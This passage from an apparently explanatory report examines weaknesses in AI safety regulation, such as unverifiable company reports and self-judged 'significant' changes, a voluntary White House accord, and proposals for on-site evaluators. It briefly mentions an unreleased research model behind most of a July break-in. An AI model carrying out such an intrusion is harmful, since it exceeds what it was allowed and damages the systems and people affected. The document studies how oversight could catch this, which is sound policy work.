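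Periodic reports also suit finished products better than systems that change every day. A company might assess a model in January, then spend February training it on internal code and connecting it to other agents. Each change could look too small to report, even if the changes together made the model far more capable. Under both the state laws and the EU code, the developer largely decides which changes are significant.

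The most serious weakness is that regulators depend on what companies tell them. The quarterly reports are summaries that omit the underlying test data, and neither state law gives regulators a way to verify them. Both laws require public reports before a model is released, but these would not have covered the research model behind most of the July break-in, because OpenAI never intended to release it. Incident reports can reveal such a model only after something has gone wrong.

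Kwon and Casper suggest basing obligations on what a system does, for example whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. Regulators would still have to trust the company's description. They could more easily check a limit on how much computing a model may use internally before it is assessed, but that limit might not track the danger closely.

At the federal level, the companies have so far made promises rather than come under new safety laws. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards, but creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks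 credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

Evaluators inside the companies would address the lack of verification most directly. American nuclear regulators already station inspectors at power plants. Similar inspectors in an AI company could check the quarterly summaries against the original data and tell competitors whether the company had paused development as promised. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. Only a binding rule could ensure that they stayed if their findings threatened a launch.
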